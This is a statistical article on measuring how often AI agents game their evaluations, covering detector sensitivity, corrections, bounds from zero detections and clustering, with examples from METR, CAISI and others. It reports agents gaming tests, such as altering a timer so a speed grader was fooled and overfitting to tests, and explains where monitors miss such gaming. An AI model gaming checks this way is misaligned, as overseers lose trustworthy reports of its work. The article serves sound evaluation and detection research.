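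METR warns against reading too much into these figures. The natural examples are few and lack variety, the prompted ones are often obvious, and models might hide gaming better than the ones in the set did. METR therefore considers a good result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The main test also left out runs with other kinds of questionable behaviour, which made it easier to tell gaming from harmless work.

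METR's method of finding the cases also favours detectors. Gaming was unlikely to enter the set if it produced an ordinary score, contained none of the keywords and escaped the automatic classifier. A detector that misses the same kind of gaming would therefore rarely be marked down for it.

MALT nevertheless reveals some surprising failures. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program altered the clock so that the grader measured a thousandth of the real time. The agent called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made real improvements without interfering with any timers. METR's monitors also missed a few obvious cases in its evaluation of GPT-5, which METR found by other means.

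### Why published sensitivities differ

The tests above give very different results:

| Detector | Gaming runs used | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Sediqin and colleagues' tracing | Planted answers with no source | 95% (36 of 38) |
| METR's best monitor | Natural cases in MALT | 87% |
| Gabor and colleagues' GPT-5 judge | Programs that any detector exposed | 82% (9 of 11) |
| METR's early monitor | Cases that the score check found | 67% (2 of 3) |
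| Sediqin and colleagues' tracing | Planted answers that code wrote | 4% (2 of 45) |

Sediqin and colleagues' detector appears at both the top and the bottom. Its rules were the same in both tests and only the planted cases differed. A sensitivity therefore belongs to a detector together with a mix of cases. If a share w of the gaming consists of answers with no source, and code wrote the rest, the overall sensitivity is:

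sensitivity = 0.95 × w + 0.04 × (1 − w)

The detector would catch about 86% of an agent's gaming runs if the agent used code in one of every ten, but only about 13% if it used code in nine of every ten. Pooling the two tests gives a detection rate of 46% (38 of 83), but that rate depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers planted, not on how often agents use each method.

METR's 87% detection rate came with false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, while GPT-5 in Gabor and colleagues' test wrongly flagged about 1%. A stricter threshold would presumably lower METR's detection rate. Detection rates also depend on the material, since a short program for a contest problem is easier to judge than a day's work by a research agent.

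An evaluator who borrows a sensitivity from another set of runs assumes that both sets contain the same mix of gaming. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed 14 gaming runs out of 385. It noted that the same monitor had caught 95% of known cases by other models, at a similar rate of false alarms. Dividing 14 by 0.95 gives about 15 gaming runs in total, so the monitor would have missed about one. With MALT's sensitivity of 87%, the total would be 16. With the 35% that *BenchShield* measured for a judge without records from the host system, it would be 40, or 10% of all the runs. The right sensitivity depends on how closely this model's gaming resembled the known cases. An evaluator can't judge that from the 14 confirmed runs, because they include only gaming that the monitor recognised.

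Dobi and colleagues deal with this problem by estimating error rates on items sampled the same way as the items they measure. They warn that a validation set chosen for convenience can misstate those rates. In an agent evaluation, the equivalent would be for people to label a random or weighted sample of the agent's own runs. A public set like MALT can still help to compare detectors or expose weaknesses before the evaluation begins.

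### Mistakes by human reviewers

All these methods except planting need people to decide which runs contain gaming. METR finds this easy when the agent describes its strategy. Otherwise, reviewers may need to know the task well and read the code carefully, and METR expects it might lose confidence in its own reviews as models improve. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that an imperfect reference standard, which here means fallible reviewers, generally biases measures of accuracy.

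The direction of the bias depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 runs in the invented log, where the detector's true sensitivity is 80%.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Gaming found among flagged runs | Gaming found among unflagged runs | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Miss 10% of gaming runs, whether flagged or not | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Also condemn 2% of honest runs | 72.9 | 35.1 | 68% |
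| Miss only half of the runs that the detector missed | 80 | 10 | 89% |

Random oversights cancel out because they reduce both counts in the same proportion. Wrongly labelling honest runs as gaming makes the detector look worse, since nearly all honest runs are unflagged and each mistake there counts as a miss. The error in the last row makes the detector look better than it is. This error is perhaps the most likely in practice, because people often miss the same subtle gaming that a language model misses.

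Reviewers can introduce a similar error by reading flagged runs carefully and only glancing at the others. Medical researchers call this differential verification. In one study of a lung scan for blood clots, 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal result, but only 57 received the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers inferred that there was no clot because no signs of one appeared later. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Evaluators can reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged runs and not telling reviewers which are which.

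Comparing two people's reports on the same runs shows how often they overlook something. The two reviewers of the coffee-ordering conversations reported defects in 15 and nine of them, including eight that both reported. If all those reports had been right, the second reviewer would have found only eight of the first one's 15, or 53%. Capture-recapture would then estimate (15 × 9)/8, or about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 they reported together. Defects hard for anyone to see would again make this estimate too low.

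Agreement between LLM judges can't replace such a check. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* gave the same verdict on 94% of runs. Prasad and colleagues then had people label 31 runs without seeing the verdicts. In 18 of the 23 clear cases where the judges agreed, the human label matched their verdict. In the other five, either both judges were wrong or the human label was. Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose mostly difficult runs, so such conflicts are probably much rarer among all runs.

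### How many gaming runs a test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of gaming runs in the test, however many honest runs it also contains. If a detector catches 80% of them, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Gaming runs in the test | Caught | 95% interval for the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 30 | 24 | 61% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
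| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

Ten cases are too few to distinguish a detector that misses half of all gaming from one that misses almost none. About 60 cases are enough to estimate the miss rate to within ten percentage points, and about 250 to within five. If METR's 87% detection rate on MALT was calculated from all 103 natural cases, its confidence interval runs from about 80% to 92%.

Small tests can also produce matching results by chance, as with METR's judge and Gabor and colleagues' GPT-5 judge, which both had a false-negative rate of 16.7%. Gabor and colleagues' rate is 2 misses in 12 by their count, with an interval from 2% to 48%. METR found 18 gaming runs in its evaluation, so its rate may be 3 misses in 18, with an interval from 4% to 41%. The judges' true false-negative rates could easily differ by a factor of five.

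Collecting enough cases from ordinary runs takes a lot of reading. If 1% of runs contain gaming, a random sample needs about 10,000 runs to yield 100 cases, and reading them at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. Evaluators therefore plant cases or collect known ones, although both change the mix of cases.

Repeated runs of the same task add less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the 100 gaming runs consist of ten runs on each of ten tasks, and the detector's results on two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the 100 runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, gives the equivalent of about 18 independent cases. If the detector catches about 80% of them, the interval is roughly 55% to 95%, and adding honest runs doesn't narrow it.

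## What a detection rate of zero allows one to conclude

An evaluator who has measured a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate can use the share of runs it flagged to estimate the share that contain gaming. This calculation is easiest when the detector has flagged some runs, but it also shows what the evaluator can conclude from a detection rate of zero.

### Correcting a detection rate

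As the first section showed, the detection rate is the sum of correct flags on gaming runs and false flags on honest ones:

detection rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives:

detection rate = false-positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Solving for the prevalence gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

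prevalence = (detection rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 8% of runs. The corrected prevalence of gaming is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 3.75%, which is less than half the flagged rate. In 1,000 runs, the detector flags about 32 of the 37.5 gaming runs and about 48 of the 962.5 honest ones, so more than half of its 80 flags are wrong.

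The 3.75% is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose the evaluator measured the error rates on labelled runs, and the detector flagged 85 of 100 gaming runs and 10 of 200 honest ones. With 80 flags in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for the prevalence is 0 to 7.7%, so the flags are compatible with no gaming. About three quarters of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate and almost none from estimating the sensitivity. Labelling 2,000 honest runs instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between 1.5% and 6.4%.

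*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to test whether a failure rate is below some limit. If the limit is 5% gaming, this detector should flag 9% of runs when the prevalence is exactly 5%. Because the flags and the error rates are both uncertain, the evaluator can declare the prevalence below 5% only if the detector flags less than about 6.2% of runs, so a detection rate of 8% would not pass.

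### Detectors that barely tell gaming from honest work

The correction divides by Youden's J, which is the detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. When J is small, a small change in the detection rate produces a large change in the estimate. All the detectors below have a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Sensitivity | J | Corrected prevalence if 7% of runs are flagged | Corrected prevalence if 8% are flagged |
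|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.80 | 2.5% | 3.75% |
| 35% | 0.30 | 6.7% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 40% | 60% |
| 6% | 0.01 | 200% | 300% |

The result in the last row is impossible, so the problem is obvious there. The 40% and 60% look like ordinary results, but they differ only because of ten flags in 1,000 runs. If sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the formula divides by zero. The detector then flags the same share of runs whatever the prevalence, so its flags provide no information about gaming.

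*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes such a judge, tested on AI-written clinical notes. It flagged 9.6% of notes that left something out and 8.9% of notes with nothing wrong, a J of less than 0.01, but it caught 84% of the notes with errors in what they stated. Its flags would therefore help estimate how often notes contain false statements, but not how often they omit something.

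Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't divide by J. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the runs under evaluation, and the evaluator subtracts the detector's average overcount in that sample from its overall detection rate. For example, if the detector flags 8% of all runs, and in a sample of 200 it flags 16 where people find eight gaming runs, it overcounts by four percentage points and the estimate is 4%. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples this method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes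 them almost useless, while those from refined versions of prediction-powered inference were 27 to 30 points wide.

That advantage depends on labelling a random sample of the same runs. Evaluators who study gaming often instead use labelled sets that contain more gaming than the runs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when prevalence differs between the two, as long as the detector's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased when prevalence differs.

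*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for when labels are scarce. It estimates the prevalence and both error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces random error. On the paper's tasks, the typical squared error fell by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when the error rates could also vary with the judge's confidence.

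None of these methods can fix a correction that uses the wrong error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with one shared pair of error rates, Gemma came out 33 points worse (interval 19 to 49). The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but they were off by much less. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and weakening the claim when J is low, rather than looking for a formula that gives a better answer.

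### From "no flags" to "no gaming"

If a detector never flags honest runs and flags none of the runs in a search, the corrected prevalence is zero divided by the sensitivity. That is zero for any sensitivity above zero, so a detector that catches 90% of gaming and one that catches 2% give the same estimate. The formula alone can't show how much the zero is worth. It helps to write out the argument that people usually have in mind:

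1. The detector examined all the runs and flagged none.
2. If a run had contained gaming, the detector would have flagged it.
3. Therefore, none of the runs contained gaming.
4. The agent behaves on similar tasks as it did in these runs.
5. Therefore, the agent doesn't game tests of this kind.

The logic is valid, and the evaluator can check the first premise in the detector's logs. Premise 4 is weak in any test that uses a sample, but the evaluator can address this by running more tasks and stating how rare a behaviour the sample could have missed. The premise "the detector would have flagged it" fails because it requires a sensitivity of 100%, which none of the detectors in the previous section had.

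Part of the argument still holds if the premise is weakened to "the detector would probably have flagged it", because a detector is unlikely to miss every one of many gaming runs. A detector with a sensitivity of 35% misses a single gaming run 65% of the time, all of three runs 27% of the time, and all of seven only 5% of the time. A zero from this detector is decent evidence against seven or more gaming runs in the log, but poor evidence against two or three. If the sensitivity is only 2 in 45, as it was for Sediqin and colleagues' detector on answers written by code, the log would have to contain 66 gaming runs for a zero to be that unlikely.

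### How much gaming a zero can rule out

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the prevalence. Assume that people review every flag and reject the false ones, so that only real gaming can produce a confirmed flag. Each run then produces one with probability prevalence × sensitivity, and if the runs are independent, the chance that n runs produce none is:

(1 − prevalence × sensitivity)^n

The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher prevalence, a search of this size would have found something more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small, gives n × prevalence × sensitivity ≈ −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. Hence:

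upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × sensitivity)

When a perfect detector finds no gaming, the "rule of three" from medical statistics gives an upper bound on the gaming rate. By this rule, if none of 300 patients has a side effect, a rate above about 1% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. An imperfect detector reduces the effective sample size, so finding nothing in 1,000 runs at a sensitivity of 35% rules out no more than finding nothing in 350 runs with a perfect detector. To rule out a gaming rate above 1%, an evaluator needs about 350 runs with no detections at a sensitivity of 85%, about 860 at 35% and 6,750 at 2 in 45.

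Confirmed flags alone give only a lower bound on the true rate, because the detector may have missed other cases. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a rate of 10.91%, measured by a judge with very few false positives but many misses, and says it should be read as "at least 10.91%". On its own, a detection rate of zero shows only that the true rate is at least 0%, which was already known before the search.

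Vets have long dealt with this problem, because countries that trade in livestock have to show that their animals are free of an infection. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Authorities instead choose a threshold, the "design prevalence", and ask how likely their survey was to find at least one case if the infection were that common. The sample-size formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all account for the test's sensitivity.

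*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out that if all tests are negative, one can conclude with measurable confidence that the prevalence is below a given threshold, but a single positive doesn't show that it is above. Likewise, one confirmed gaming run in 1,000 shows that the agent sometimes games, but the rate could still be very low.

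### CAISI's zeros on SWE-bench Verified

CAISI searched the logs of five models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one run per model on each task. It found no runs in which GPT-5, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed by looking up a later version of the code or by satisfying the tests without a real fix. It found two cases of o3 looking up code and five of o4-mini overfitting to the tests.

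Three language models reviewed each transcript. CAISI gave them a list of the known kinds of cheating for the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and a general category called "other". This category gave the reviewers a place to record unexpected behavior, which the judge in the coffee-ordering system lacked. The reviewers also saw the original score and the official fix for the bug. For every category that applied, they returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. They could separately mark cheating that had led directly to a successful solution.

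The system then combined the three answers, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. If a reviewer that reports nothing counts as 0, confidences of 9 and 4 from the other two give an average of 4.3, so the case goes unreported even though two of the three models noticed it. Human review makes false positives unlikely among the reported successes, but CAISI warns that false negatives are still possible and that its figures reflect what the current tool detected and should not be read as absolute claims about any model.

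CAISI doesn't give a sensitivity for this system, so the bound depends on what one assumes:

| Assumed sensitivity | 95% upper bound from 498 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 85% | 0.7% |
| 35% | 1.7% |
| 2 in 45 (4.4%) | 13.5% |
| Unknown | None |

The 35% figure comes from the judge that *BenchShield* tested without records from the host system. CAISI's reviewers probably do better on these tasks, since they can compare each submission with the official fix. The 2 in 45 figure is deliberately pessimistic and is based on few cases. If the true sensitivity were 1%, which those cases don't exclude, the bound would be 60%.

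If the sensitivity of the search is unknown, it could be zero, and then any prevalence of gaming is compatible with the result. A sensitivity of zero is unlikely for some kinds of gaming, because the same reviewers caught o4-mini overfitting to the tests on the same benchmark, but this does not show what share of such cases they recognise.

The bounds also apply only to successful gaming, not to attempts such as the ineffective test edits that all five models made.

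Reviewers found no cases of overfitting on SWE-bench for GPT-5 and five for o4-mini, which is weak evidence that GPT-5 games the benchmark less, even if the reviewers are equally good at spotting both models' gaming. If both models had the same rate, all five cases would still fall to one of them about 6% of the time. And at a sensitivity of 35%, GPT-5's true rate could still be 1.7%, which is higher than the 1% that CAISI detected for o4-mini.

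A similar calculation applies to two tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appear to conflict. Gabor and colleagues found no gaming by this model on *EvilGenie*, while Anthropic found 1% on its own coding tasks with both of its detection methods. If the true rate were 1% on both, the model would still show no gaming on *EvilGenie*'s 154 problems about 21% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance.

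A detector with a high average sensitivity can still miss one kind of gaming entirely. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026), researchers inserted faults into agents' runs on a medical benchmark. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of these faults, but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. With a sensitivity of 91%, 498 clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.7% for faults in the mixture that the researchers planted, but no bound for skipped checks. Among 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted, a rule-based checker flagged nine with this kind of fault, in which the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that would justify this decision. An evaluator who finds nothing should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of gaming with a measured sensitivity, and list the kinds that have no bound.

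### Does a silent gate bound anything?

Zhang and colleagues are much more pessimistic. Their gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch with 23 confirmed defects. For this gate, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, however many defects there are. They conclude that someone who receives a rate of 0% "cannot bound the true rate at all" without independent human data.

This is right for Zhang and colleagues' own gate, which never used the judge's quality scores and so had zero sensitivity to quality defects by construction. They calculate an upper bound of 3.7% from the 100 conversations, but this bounds how often the gate fails a conversation, not how often a conversation has a defect. To bound the defect rate, they would have to divide by the gate's sensitivity, and the 23 missed defects show only that this is probably below 13% and could be zero.

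The claim is also right for a detector that nobody has tested, but it is too strong for all detectors that flag nothing. If a gate had a known sensitivity of 20% and its errors were independent, 100 conversations without a flag would put the prevalence of defects below about 15%. This bound is loose, but it would exclude the defect rate of one in two that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate how badly a gate can undercount.

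A detection rate of zero can still give an upper bound on prevalence, which their argument misses by treating the correction as the only way to use the zero. The correction multiplies the gate's rate by some factor, and zero times any factor is zero, so it can't improve the estimate. The upper bound comes from comparing zero detections with what the detector would have flagged at various levels of prevalence. A detector that usually catches defects would have flagged some if there had been many.

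A measured sensitivity is arguably a form of independent human data, since people had to label or plant the cases. If so, Zhang and colleagues' position is consistent with the formula. However, they also write, without the qualification about human data, that a near-zero rate is "uninformative about true prevalence", which is false for a detector with a known, positive sensitivity.

Evaluators who can't measure the detector's sensitivity can instead read a random sample of runs themselves. If they read 100 runs and find no gaming, the prevalence is below about 3% with 95% confidence, assuming they would have recognised any gaming. Prediction-powered inference gives the same estimate as reading the sample when the detector flags nothing. It takes the detector's rate on the unlabelled runs and subtracts its overcount on the labelled ones. Here the rate is zero and the overcount is minus the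 share of gaming that people found, so the estimate equals that share and is only as precise as the labelled sample allows.

*MCPHunt* (2026) tests whether agents that use several tool servers leak secret values, using a detector that searches the agents' outgoing messages for exact copies of these values. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed 150 runs for which the detection rate was zero, looking for partial copies and descriptions as well. It flagged 12 of them, or 8%, with a 95% interval from 4.6% to 13.5%. *MCPHunt* cautions that this is not a false-negative rate, because one judge made the decisions and the interval doesn't account for that judge's mistakes. Most importantly, the judge was looking for a broader kind of leak than the detector was designed to find.

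### Absence of evidence as evidence of absence

A failed search can be evidence of absence. Someone who looks for a car in a garage and doesn't see it can sensibly conclude that it isn't there. By the same reasoning, one could object that hundreds of clean runs are evidence that an agent doesn't game its evaluations.

The objection is correct, and Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence the clean runs provide. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that the agent never games and that it games in 5% of runs. People reject all false flags, so an agent that never games always produces a clean log. An agent that games in 5% of runs produces 100 clean runs with probability (1 − 0.05 × sensitivity)^100. With a sensitivity of 20%, this is 0.99^100, or 37%. The probability that the agent games then falls from 50% to 0.37/(1 + 0.37), or 27%.

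| Sensitivity | Chance of 100 clean runs if the agent games in 5% | Remaining probability that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 37% | 27% |
| 35% | 17% | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |

The clean runs are evidence against gaming if the detector's sensitivity is above zero. At 90% sensitivity, they nearly rule out gaming. At 20%, they lower its probability from one half to about a quarter, which is not enough to rely on. At zero, they leave the probability unchanged.

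The answer also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. If earlier versions of the agent often gamed similar tests, the evaluator might start with a 90% probability that this one does too. The same 100 clean runs then reduce that probability to 77% at a sensitivity of 20%, and to 8% at a sensitivity of 90%. The result also depends on how often a gaming agent is assumed to game. If the evaluator starts from even odds but assumes a rate of only 0.5% of runs, the probability of gaming is still 39% after the clean runs, even at a sensitivity of 90%, because 100 runs are too few to provide much evidence about such rare behaviour.

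Uncertainty about the detector's sensitivity makes a clean log weaker evidence than the average sensitivity implies. Suppose the detector catches 90% of gaming if the agent uses familiar tricks and none if it uses a new one, and the evaluator considers these equally likely. An agent that uses a new trick always produces a clean log, so the overall chance of a clean log from a gaming agent is about half, and the probability of gaming after 100 clean runs is 34%. Putting the average sensitivity of 45% into the formula would wrongly give 9%.

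More runs with the same detector hardly lower the probability of gaming. It is still one third after 10,000 clean runs, because they rule out the familiar tricks but provide no evidence against the one the detector misses. Only a different detector, or people reading the transcripts, could lower the probability further.

Epidemiologists use the same method to decide whether a disease has disappeared. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* applies it to wild polio in Nigeria, calculating the probability that infection in a region is no higher than a chosen level, given that surveillance found nothing. The calculation assumes there are no false positives because health workers follow up every positive result until they can confirm it, much as CAISI's staff did with successful gaming.

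A related figure can sound more reassuring than it should. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged runs that are honest, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives its formula:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

If 1% of runs contain gaming, a detector that never flags anything has a negative predictive value of 99%. This value is high because gaming is rare, so it is not evidence that the detector works.

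### When a zero discredits the detector

So far, a zero has meant that no flag survived human review. If the detector produced no flags at all, the result may be suspect. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% should flag about 15 of 300 honest runs. The chance that it flags none is 0.95^300, or about two in ten million. If some runs contain gaming, and the detector flags gaming runs more often than honest ones, the chance is even smaller. A detector with those error rates would therefore almost certainly have flagged something, whether or not the agent gamed the evaluation.

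The false-positive rates that Quan and colleagues measured for three language models show how quickly silence becomes suspicious:

| Detector | False-positive rate | Chance of no flags in 100 honest runs | Runs after which this chance is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 11% | 135 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 3% | 85 |
| Invented detector from above | 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | Practically zero | 7 |

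The last column is roughly 3 divided by the false-positive rate, by the rule of three. An evaluator who runs GPT-5 Nano on a dozen transcripts and gets no flags should look for a fault before drawing any conclusion about the agent. With a detector that wrongly flags one run in 1,000, getting no flags suggests a fault only after about 3,000 runs.

A detection rate of zero can have many ordinary explanations. The software may have sent the judge empty transcripts or failed to read its answers, or someone may have set the threshold above every score. The detector may also work but behave differently on these runs than on the calibration set, perhaps because the tasks are simpler and honest work looks less suspicious, or because the judge rates everything in this format as harmless.

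The last possibility is the hardest to deal with, because a detector that has become less likely to flag honest runs has probably become less likely to flag gaming too. The absence of flags shows that the 5% false-positive rate doesn't apply to the new runs, so there is little reason to trust the 85% sensitivity the evaluator measured alongside it, or an upper bound on the gaming rate calculated from that sensitivity as 3/(300 × 0.85), or 1.2%.

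The usual formulas don't clearly show that a detector may be broken. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or −6.25%, which many analysts would round up to zero. The test by Feng and colleagues only checks whether the detection rate is low enough. In the example above, the detector had to flag less than 6.2% of runs, so a broken detector that flags none passes easily.

Researchers who test for diseases expect some positives even where there is no disease. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how many positives a survey may contain and still show, with 99% confidence, that the prevalence is below 1%. For a test with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%, the limit is 187 positives in a sample of 7,500. In a sample of 100, the limit is zero, which a region with no disease would meet only 13% of the time.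 If a survey allowed no positives, passing it would therefore mostly be a result of luck or a faulty test.

This check requires the number of flags raised before review. CAISI's zeros are not suspicious, because they count only confirmed cases, and its deliberately overzealous reviewers had flagged many other things. METR's search for sandbagging also ended with no confirmed cases, but the monitor had flagged seven of 51 runs, so it was working. If METR had published only the final zero, readers could not have known whether the monitor was even switched on.

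Evaluators can rule out the crudest faults behind a detection rate of zero by planting a few cases. If an evaluator adds ten obvious gaming runs to the log and the detector flags none of them, something is broken. If it flags all ten, the transcripts are reaching the judge and its answers are being counted, though this doesn't show how well the detector catches subtle gaming.

### Repeated runs of the same task

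The upper bound assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. An agent can't game a task that has no loophole, however many times it is run, and it may exploit an easy loophole every time, as o3 did in all 21 runs of one RE-Bench task. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 50 times on each of 20 tasks, and a perfect detector finds no gaming in the 1,000 runs. To judge what this implies about similar tasks, the evaluator can calculate the equivalent number of independent runs, as with the calibration set in the previous section, by dividing 1,000 by 1 + (50 − 1) × the correlation between runs of the same task.

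| Correlation between runs of one task | Equivalent number of independent runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

The bounds use the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high for small samples. With a correlation of 1, each task is either always gamed or never gamed, so the other 49 runs of each task add no information and the evaluator has only 20 independent observations. A clean log contains no gaming from which to estimate the correlation, so the evaluator has to estimate it from other agents or assume it is 1.

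The 0.3% is still a valid bound on the average rate of gaming on those 20 tasks, as long as the agent starts each run afresh and the detector works equally well on all of them. It is the figure needed to correct the agent's score on this benchmark. The bottom of the table is the part to use for predicting how the agent would behave on new tasks of the same kind. For that purpose, 200 tasks with five runs each are much better than 20 tasks with 50 runs each, and CAISI's 498 tasks with one run each are better still.

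Even different tasks can share a loophole, for example if they come from the same software project and all leave later versions of the code in its history. Testing more models on the same tasks doesn't solve this. GPT-5, Opus 4 and R1-0528 together had 1,494 runs without detected success. With a perfect detector, this would support a bound of 0.2% only if the runs were independent. All three models worked on the same 498 tasks, so if those tasks happened to offer few opportunities for gaming, all three would have fewer successes. A pooled figure would also describe only the average of the three models.

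Researchers looking for infections often respond to clustering by collecting more samples. In *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation*, the formula for independent samples gave a sample size of about 300 birds. The researchers collected the equivalent of 1,000 per shed, partly because infected birds might be clustered in certain places. For an agent evaluation, the extra samples should be new tasks rather than more runs of the old ones.

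Reading the same run several times doesn't create new observations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports statistics that count three passes over the same clinical notes as three independent observations, and acknowledges that this inflates the statistics. Having three reviewers read each transcript may raise sensitivity, as CAISI intended, but the sample is still 498 runs. The detector's mistakes can also cluster by task. If the judge is wrong about what one task permits, that single error may lead it to clear the same exploit in all 50 runs of the task.

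## Detectors fitted to one agent's way of writing

A detector's mistakes can cluster by agent as well as by task. Agents differ in how they word their reasoning, comment their code and order the steps of an exploit. If a detector responds to one agent's habits instead of the exploit itself, it will catch most gaming by agents that share those habits and little by agents that don't.

Suppose that agents A and B each game 10% of their runs, and that the detector never flags honest runs. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for A and 0.05 for B. In 100 runs per agent, the evaluator can expect 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 flags for A and 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 flags for B. The chance of seeing no flags is:

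- for A, (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)^100 = 0.91^100, or less than one in 10,000
- for B, (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^100 = 0.995^100, or 61%

A and B game at the same rate, but the detector flags A more often. An evaluator who sees nine flags for A and none for B will probably conclude that B games less. A significance test would support this conclusion, because if every flag were equally likely to come from either agent, all nine would fall on the same one only 0.4% of the time.

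Applying the detector's sensitivity on A to B gives an upper bound of 3/(100 × 0.9), or 3.3%, which is a third of B's true rate. Using its sensitivity on B instead gives a bound of about 60%. More runs don't correct the error. In 1,000 runs of B, the detector flags about five, and dividing that 0.5% by 0.9 gives an estimated prevalence of 0.6%.

A calibration set that mixes agents can hide the problem. If it contains 95 gaming runs by agent A and five by agent B, the detector catches about 86 of the 100, so the evaluator reports a sensitivity of 86%. Kezendirane cites a benchmark by Thaman (2026) on which gaming rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 leading models. Such a range reflects a difference in behaviour only if the detector is about equally sensitive to all the models.

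### How the dependence arises

The search for labelled cases can fit a detector to one agent's way of writing. METR found MALT's natural gaming runs partly by searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack". Suppose an agent has 50 gaming runs and uses one of these words in half of them. A keyword search finds those 25, and they become the calibration set. A detector that relies on the same words then has a measured sensitivity of 100%, although it misses half of the agent's gaming runs. It would miss every gaming run by an agent that never uses the words. METR's other search methods reduce this problem but don't remove it.

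The labelled runs may also come from very few models. METR's list of the runs in MALT gives this breakdown:

| Agent | Natural gaming runs | Reviewed honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 504 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 484 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Others | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 98 | 1,014 |

The total is 98 instead of METR's 103, apparently because METR counted labels rather than runs, and five runs carry both of the labels it treats as gaming.

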